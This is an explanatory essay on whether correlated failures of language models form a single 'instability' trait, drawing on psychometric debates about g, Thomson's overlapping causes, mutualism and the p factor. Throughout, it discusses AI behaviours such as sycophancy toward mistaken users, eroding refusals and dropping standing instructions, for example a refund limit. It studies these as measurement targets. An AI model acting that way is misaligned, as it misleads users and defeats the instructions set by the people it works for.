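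Matching proportions could still come from several mechanisms that the training happened to change together. The tester could check this by finding the internal direction along which the trained copies differ most from their controls and reversing only that change while the model runs. If all four behaviours return to their original levels and the model remains just as capable, the direction is a good candidate for the shared cause. If only sycophancy returns to its original level, the other improvements had a different cause.

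## Deciding whether a factor is a real trait

Suppose an instability factor fits better than the alternative factor models, mostly remains after controlling for general capability, and doesn't depend on any one developer's models. The tester can then say that models that do badly on one of the four tests tend to do badly on the others. Many readers will hear the stronger claim that these models contain more of something called instability, which makes them fail. That inference is reification, because it treats a pattern in scores as the cause of the scores.

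### The dispute over general intelligence

The longest-running argument about reification concerns human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that the correlations roughly follow the product rule. He attributed this to a single general factor, g, which he later described as a kind of mental energy. Other psychologists have since proposed processing speed, working memory or brain size as the cause. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports that none of these is generally accepted as the single cause.

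The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made reification his main charge against g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He imagined analysing his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the distance between galaxies over ten years. All five rise together, so they have a large but meaningless first component. Scores pooled from several generations of language models could produce the same kind of component. Gould's example shows that a large component needs further evidence before anyone treats it as a cause. It doesn't show that g is unreal, since a shared trend over time can't explain correlations among people tested in the same year.

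An instability factor could be a single property of each model that affects all four behaviours. It could also be a summary the tester builds from the scores, or it could result from many small, overlapping causes or from behaviours that strengthen one another.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, explain the difference between the first two. In a reflective model, the latent variable comes first and the indicators depend on it. Dominant people are more likely to say that they would make good military leaders because they are dominant. In a formative model, the indicators come first. Income, education and neighbourhood make up a person's socioeconomic status, which goes up because she gets a raise. For instability, the two models are

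reflective: x = λf + e, for each behaviour

formative: f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

where the w's are weights. A formative model can also include a remainder.

Borsboom (2006) points out that principal components are formative, so they can't cause the scores they summarise. The first components reported by Petrova and Burden and by OpenAI's researchers therefore can't explain why a model is sycophantic, any more than a student's average mark can explain why she failed chemistry. A common factor could explain the sycophancy, but a factor model's good fit to the data isn't enough to show that it does.

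### Twelve causes and no general factor

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that overlapping causes can produce what looks like a general factor. For example, suppose the four behaviours have twelve independent causes, and each pair of behaviours shares two that no other behaviour has.

| Pair of behaviours | Causes they share |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy and refusal erosion | 1, 2 |
| Sycophancy and constraint override | 3, 4 |
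| Sycophancy and reasoning drift | 5, 6 |
| Refusal erosion and constraint override | 7, 8 |
| Refusal erosion and reasoning drift | 9, 10 |
| Constraint override and reasoning drift | 11, 12 |

The causes could be twelve sets of training conversations that developers include or leave out independently of one another. One set might feature users who get upset when the model won't do what they want, and including it would affect sycophancy and refusal erosion but not the other two.

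Each behaviour appears in three rows, so it has six causes. If each cause has a variance of 1 and a behaviour's score is the sum of its six causes, every score has a variance of 6. Any two behaviours share two causes, so their covariance is 2 and their correlation is 2/6, or 0.33.

All six correlations are 1/3, so all three tetrad products are 1/9. A single factor on which every behaviour loads at 0.58 (the square root of 1/3) reproduces the correlations perfectly, even though no cause affects more than two behaviours. Testing more models wouldn't help, because the one-factor model has no misfit to detect.

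The total score in this example still measures the sum of the twelve causes. Each cause affects exactly two behaviours, so adding the four scores counts every cause twice. But two models can have the same total for entirely different reasons, and a developer who lowers one model's total can't tell from the total alone which causes have changed.

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson did this on a larger scale with dice. He designed ten imaginary tests that depended on 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but none towards more than five. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. The dice scored 1.04 on Spearman's criterion for detecting a general factor, where a perfect result was 1. Thomson calculated that telling his arrangement from a real general factor would require testing more than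 a thousand people. He also warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction, since the correlations were compatible with either answer.

Thomson arranged the overlaps to get this result, but he argued that the criterion fails as a proof if such an arrangement is even possible. The arrangement doesn't have to be exact either. If sycophancy and refusal erosion shared three causes instead of two, the tetrad products would be 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10, a difference far too small to detect with 24 models.

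Thomson later dropped the careful arrangement and let each test draw on a pool of causes at random. This version can reproduce matrix A, the earlier example with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose sycophancy draws on 64% of the pool, refusal erosion on 49%, constraint override on 36% and reasoning drift on 25%. On average, the first two share 0.64 × 0.49 = 0.31 of the pool. Dividing by √(0.64 × 0.49) gives a correlation of 0.56, as in matrix A, and the other five correlations also match.

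Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that a cause any test can draw on is already part of general ability, so Thomson only divided g into small parts. This is a good objection to the random version, where a model with a worse pool would tend to do worse at everything. It doesn't apply to the twelve causes in the table, because each can affect only two behaviours. Thomson's theory therefore needs either a fairly even pattern of overlaps or a pool that looks a lot like a general factor.

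Better statistics won't settle whether a factor is a real trait. *Measuring mental capacity* shows how to fit a modern version of Thomson's model and describes it as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two models give very different accounts of how the brain works.

### Behaviours that reinforce one another

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation of g, called mutualism, in which mental abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make her memory more efficient. The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

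growth rate of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and Σ sums over the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits on these abilities were uncorrelated, and M, the strength of mutual help between abilities, was always 0.05. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and one factor fitted them well. A second simulation removed the mutual help and used limits that correlated at 0.5. It gave nearly the same results.

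Four behaviours need stronger links to produce the same pattern. If each failure raises each of the others by about 0.12 of its own level, and the K's are unrelated and vary equally, all six correlations are 0.33, the same as those the twelve causes produced.

In a language model, most of this reinforcement would have to happen during training, because the model's weights normally don't change after release. Suppose a model has learned to agree with mistaken users, and raters like the agreement. Training on their ratings might also reward the model for dropping instructions that users find annoying. Dropping them would make its conversations more agreeable, which could strengthen the sycophancy. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have shown that it happens.

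If mutualism explains the correlations, they should grow as training proceeds. The equivalent prediction has had little support in humans. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) measured the strength of the general factor in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. It rose only slightly up to about age 10, and much of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests. This is weak evidence against mutualism, however, because in some of van der Maas and colleagues' simulations the general factor reached full strength very early in development.

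Under mutualism, a high loading also doesn't show the direction of influence. In another simulation, one ability had the highest loading both when it strongly influenced all the others and when all the others strongly influenced it. A developer who trains against the behaviour with the highest loading might therefore pick one that is influenced by the others but doesn't influence them.

### What the readings predict under intervention

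All four readings can be consistent with every correlation, but they imply different results when someone changes a model. The table shows what each reading implies for the other three behaviours when training reduces sycophancy.

| Reading of the factor | Effect on the other three behaviours |
|---|---|
| A common cause | They improve in proportion to their loadings if the training changes the cause. They stay the same if it changes only what is specific to sycophancy. |
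| A summary index | The index makes no prediction. It improves because one of its parts did. |
| Overlapping small causes | They improve only where they share the causes that the training changed. |
| Mutual reinforcement | They improve somewhat if the change comes while the model is still learning, and hardly at all if it comes afterwards. |

A broad intervention can make several separate causes look like one common cause. In the twelve-cause example, changing cause 1 reduces sycophancy and refusal erosion equally and does not affect the other two behaviours, which no single common cause would do. But training that reduces all six of sycophancy's causes also reduces each of the other three behaviours by a third as much, which would look like the effect of a common cause that influences those three equally. To distinguish separate causes from a common one, a tester needs several narrow interventions,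 such as removing one set of training conversations at a time.

Intervening both early in training and after it can distinguish reinforcement from a common cause. If the behaviours reinforce each other with links of 0.12, lowering sycophancy by one unit early in training would eventually lower each of the others by about 0.15 units, but suppressing it in the finished model would not change them. If the behaviours have a common cause, changing that cause should affect all four, even in a finished model.

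Narrower tests can also help. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that correlations produced by overlapping causes are a kind of measurement artefact, and would vanish if each test measured only what it was meant to. Suppose the tests of constraint override and reasoning drift both use very long conversations, and shortening the conversations halves the correlation between the scores. Part of the correlation then came from both tests also measuring how well models handle long text. A correlation that survives several such changes is harder to explain by overlap.

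### Whether a useful factor has to be real

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that using a reflective factor model commits a researcher to the view that the factor is real.

A tester can be wrong about which of two models is less stable. Noise might give model A a higher instability score than model B, although B is really less stable. This mistake is possible only if there is a fact about which model is less stable. If instability were just the score, A would be less stable by definition. Estimating a factor score also assumes that there is something to estimate.

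Another reason is that different tests can measure the same thing. If a latent variable were only the operations used to measure it, a test made of items a and b would measure one variable and a test made of b and c would measure another. We couldn't then ask whether all three items measure the same thing, which is the question factor analysis is supposed to answer.

They also reject the idea that a "true" model is just one that fits. A model with two correlated factors reproduces matrix B exactly, and so does a model with a general factor and specific factors. If being true meant only fitting, assuming one model would be the same as assuming the other, even though they contain different variables.

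These arguments show what a tester assumes by using the model, but not that the assumption is correct. Borsboom and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention a demonstration that coin tosses can fit a standard test model perfectly. They also limit what kind of cause a factor can be. A factor found by comparing people can explain why Einstein scored higher than someone else, but doesn't describe anything that operated inside Einstein. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable can't be a cause unless it acts within individuals. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. For language models, training experiments on copies of one model could partly settle the disagreement.

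An instrumentalist would reply that a predictor can be useful whether or not it measures a real trait. An insurer can charge more for red cars if their owners have more accidents, without believing that the color causes the accidents. Likewise, a model's average score on four tests is useful if it predicts how often users complain. Van der Maas and colleagues accept g as this kind of index, useful for prediction but not representing any single process.

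Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, take a similar view of intelligence in language models. They propose replacing it with generality, which they first define as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks:

E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is how well model M does on task t, and Q gives the frequency of each task. The formula has no latent variable. The paper adds that two models with the same average can fail on quite different tasks, so a good evaluation also has to show how performance changes with difficulty.

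The instrumentalist position is sound for prediction, but it implies that the weights in a stability score should come from how people will use the model, not from a factor analysis. In the earlier example of two models with the same average, one only gave in to mistaken users and the other only dropped standing instructions, each in 40% of the relevant cases. If they are used for tutoring, with nine mistaken students for every standing instruction that comes under strain, their expected failure rates are 36% and 4%. For a drafting tool with the opposite mix, the rates are 4% and 36%, so no single set of weights suits both uses.

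Borsboom and colleagues see no principled reason to take a factor's weights from a theory about latent variables if the factor is only a device for summarising data. An instrumentalist also has little basis for expecting a prediction to hold after developers change how they train models, whereas someone who has identified a cause can at least check whether it is still there.

### The p factor in psychiatry

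Psychiatry has had a similar argument more recently. People with one mental disorder are more likely to have others, even very different ones, and factor analyses of symptoms often find a general factor, which researchers called p by analogy with g. *Going "Up" to Move Forward* describes how some researchers believed that p determines a person's propensity towards all common psychiatric symptoms, which is a much stronger claim than that the symptoms are correlated.

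*Defining the p-factor* (Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro, 2023) lists five theories of what p is: a tendency to negative emotion, impulsive reactions to emotion, disordered thinking, poor cognitive functioning and general impairment. It notes that researchers had mostly inferred these theories from which diagnoses loaded most strongly, in studies that covered different diagnoses. If testers named an instability factor after its highest loadings, the name could likewise depend on which tests they had included. If sycophancy and refusal erosion loaded highest, one tester might call the factor weakness under social pressure, while another who had included more tests of long conversations might call it poor memory.

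Critics of p have other complaints that apply to language models. They say that a simple total would do as well as a latent factor, that the loadings don't replicate from study to study, and that p may partly reflect the habits of whoever rates the symptoms. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* summarises these criticisms, suggests they may be misguided, and defends p's statistical properties. For instability, the complaint about raters is particularly serious when a single AI judge scores every behaviour.

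Defenders of p also point to its consistency. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* reports that p scores from three kinds of factor model were very highly correlated. This answers the objection that p is a product of one statistical method, but it is little help in deciding whether p has a single cause. In the twelve-cause example, an equally weighted total of the four behaviours correlates at 0.97 with a total weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1. The two totals rank the models in nearly the same order, even though there is no general cause for either to measure.

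### When the factor is a record of training

The most likely outside cause of an instability factor is how much safety training each developer did. Suppose half the models in a study had thorough safety training and half had very little, and the four behaviours are unrelated within each half. If the halves' averages differ by two within-half standard deviations on every behaviour, all six correlations across the full set of models are 0.50. One factor with loadings of 0.71 fits perfectly, but it only reflects which half a model belongs to.

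Borsboom and colleagues describe the general result behind this example. Correlations alone can't distinguish one continuous factor from two types of individual, or five factors from six types. Other features of the data sometimes can. In this example, a simple plot of each model's average across the four scores would show two separate clusters. If the amount of training varied gradually between developers, there would be no clusters.

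Safety training would be a real common cause in this example, since it explains why some models fail more than others, but it isn't a trait of the models. Similarly, a careful car factory makes cars with good brakes, good paint and doors that close properly. The factory's care explains why these qualities go together across cars, but it isn't a trait of the cars themselves, so repairing a car's brakes won't improve its paint.

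A tester could look for this by comparing the same models before and after safety training. If the four behaviours correlate only after it, the factor probably reflects the training. Correlations already present before safety training would point to something else, such as general capability or a trait the models acquired earlier. The earlier versions need enough chat training to hold a conversation, because a model that just repeats itself can look stable.

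A factor that reflects how models were trained can still help a buyer identify which developers were thorough, but it is less dependable for prediction. Once a stability score matters commercially, a developer can train for the easiest test in it and ignore the others, and the correlation that justified the score will weaken.

### Measuring what a model would do

Another approach bases the trait on facts about each model rather than on differences between models. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (2026), Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues argue that a model's capabilities and propensities are dispositions, facts about what it would do under various conditions. A wine glass is fragile even when safe in a cupboard, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. Measuring its fragility means finding out how hard a hit it takes to break it.

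On this account, measuring a disposition has four steps. The tester specifies exactly which system is under test, proposes which features of the situation affect the behaviour, puts those features on a scale without looking at how the system performs, and then varies them to see how the behaviour changes. The result is a function,

p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of behaviour v in a situation with features π, for a system with properties θ.

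For sycophancy, π could include how many times the user objects. Two invented models show why the whole curve matters.

| | 1 objection | 5 objections | 10 objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A gives in | 8% | 38% | 88% |
| Model B gives in | 29% | 38% | 50% |

A test that stops at five objections gives both models the same score, but A is much better with a user who objects once and B with one who keeps objecting. The curves show this without reference to any other model.

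Voudouris and colleagues compare most evaluations to measuring the temperature of tea with odd indicators, such as whether a piece of chocolate melts or a hand flinches. If five out of eight react, the tea's temperature is "62.5%". This number rises with the real temperature, but it also depends on which indicators someone happened to have. They make a similar objection to latent variables derived only from scores. Adding or removing models changes the estimates, although a model's dispositions can't depend on which other models were tested with it. They consider this a particular risk in AI because the available models are few and closely related.

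This is a strong objection to treating a factor score as a property of one model. It is weaker against using factor analysis to find out whether failures correlate across models, since that question is about a group. Voudouris and colleagues also still accept latent variables where a theory predicts in advance what should make a test harder.

Their account suggests that instability may not be one kind of disposition. They define capabilities by how behaviour changes with the demands of a task, and propensities by how it changes with incentives. Sycophancy depends largely on incentives, such as whether disagreeing would disappoint the user. Reasoning drift depends more on demands, such as how many steps the model has to keep consistent. Sycophancy and reasoning drift could still correlate, but a combined score would mix propensity with capability.

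A higher level of a propensity isn't always better. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a method that gives each task an interval of propensity levels. If nothing else affects the result, a model succeeds when its level falls within the interval and fails when it falls outside. For example, a model must not yield too easily if it is to resist a stranger's false claim, but it must yield enough to accept a correction from a reliable source.

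Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that there is no mature theory of which features of a situation matter for language models, so researchers who first try this approach will probably choose some of those features badly. Early results are encouraging, though. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that adding propensities to capabilities improved predictions of how models perform.

### What a mistake costs

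Someone deciding whether to report a single stability score can make the mistake of presenting separate behaviours as one trait, or of separating scores that have a common cause.

The first mistake leads people to rely on behaviour that nobody has tested. Suppose a model fails 40% of the time on each of the four tests, and its developer eliminates sycophancy without changing anything else. The average failure rate falls from 40% to 30%. If a shop uses the model to handle refunds and has told it never to pay out more than $100, the shop might reasonably expect fewer mistakes, but the model will break that instruction as often as before.

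A developer can also waste effort if the factor only reflects past safety training. A team that trains against sycophancy in the hope of reducing all four failures will then reduce only sycophancy, and it might not find out for months if it checks the result with the average score.

Keeping the scores separate when the behaviours have a common cause has other drawbacks. A developer may miss a shared fix, and a buyer who learns that a model is sycophantic may see no reason to check whether it also drops refusals. Each separate score is also a noisier measure of the common cause than the average is. If each of the four behaviours loads on the common cause at 0.58, a single score correlates with it at 0.58, but the average of all four correlates with it at 0.82.

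The first mistake is usually worse when someone is choosing a model for a particular job, because testing the behaviour that matters is a small burden compared with a failure in use. That testing is needed even if the factor is real. If sycophancy and constraint override correlate at 0.33, about a third of the least sycophantic quarter of models will be worse than average at keeping to instructions. In research on the causes of instability, overlooking a common factor may be the worse mistake, because several teams could end up looking for separate explanations of the same thing.

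Publishers can limit both kinds of damage by reporting a score together with the four failure rates, the weights used to combine them and the list of models compared. They should call the score an index unless interventions have shown a common cause. A buyer may find the worst of the four rates more useful than the average, which can hide one very high rate.
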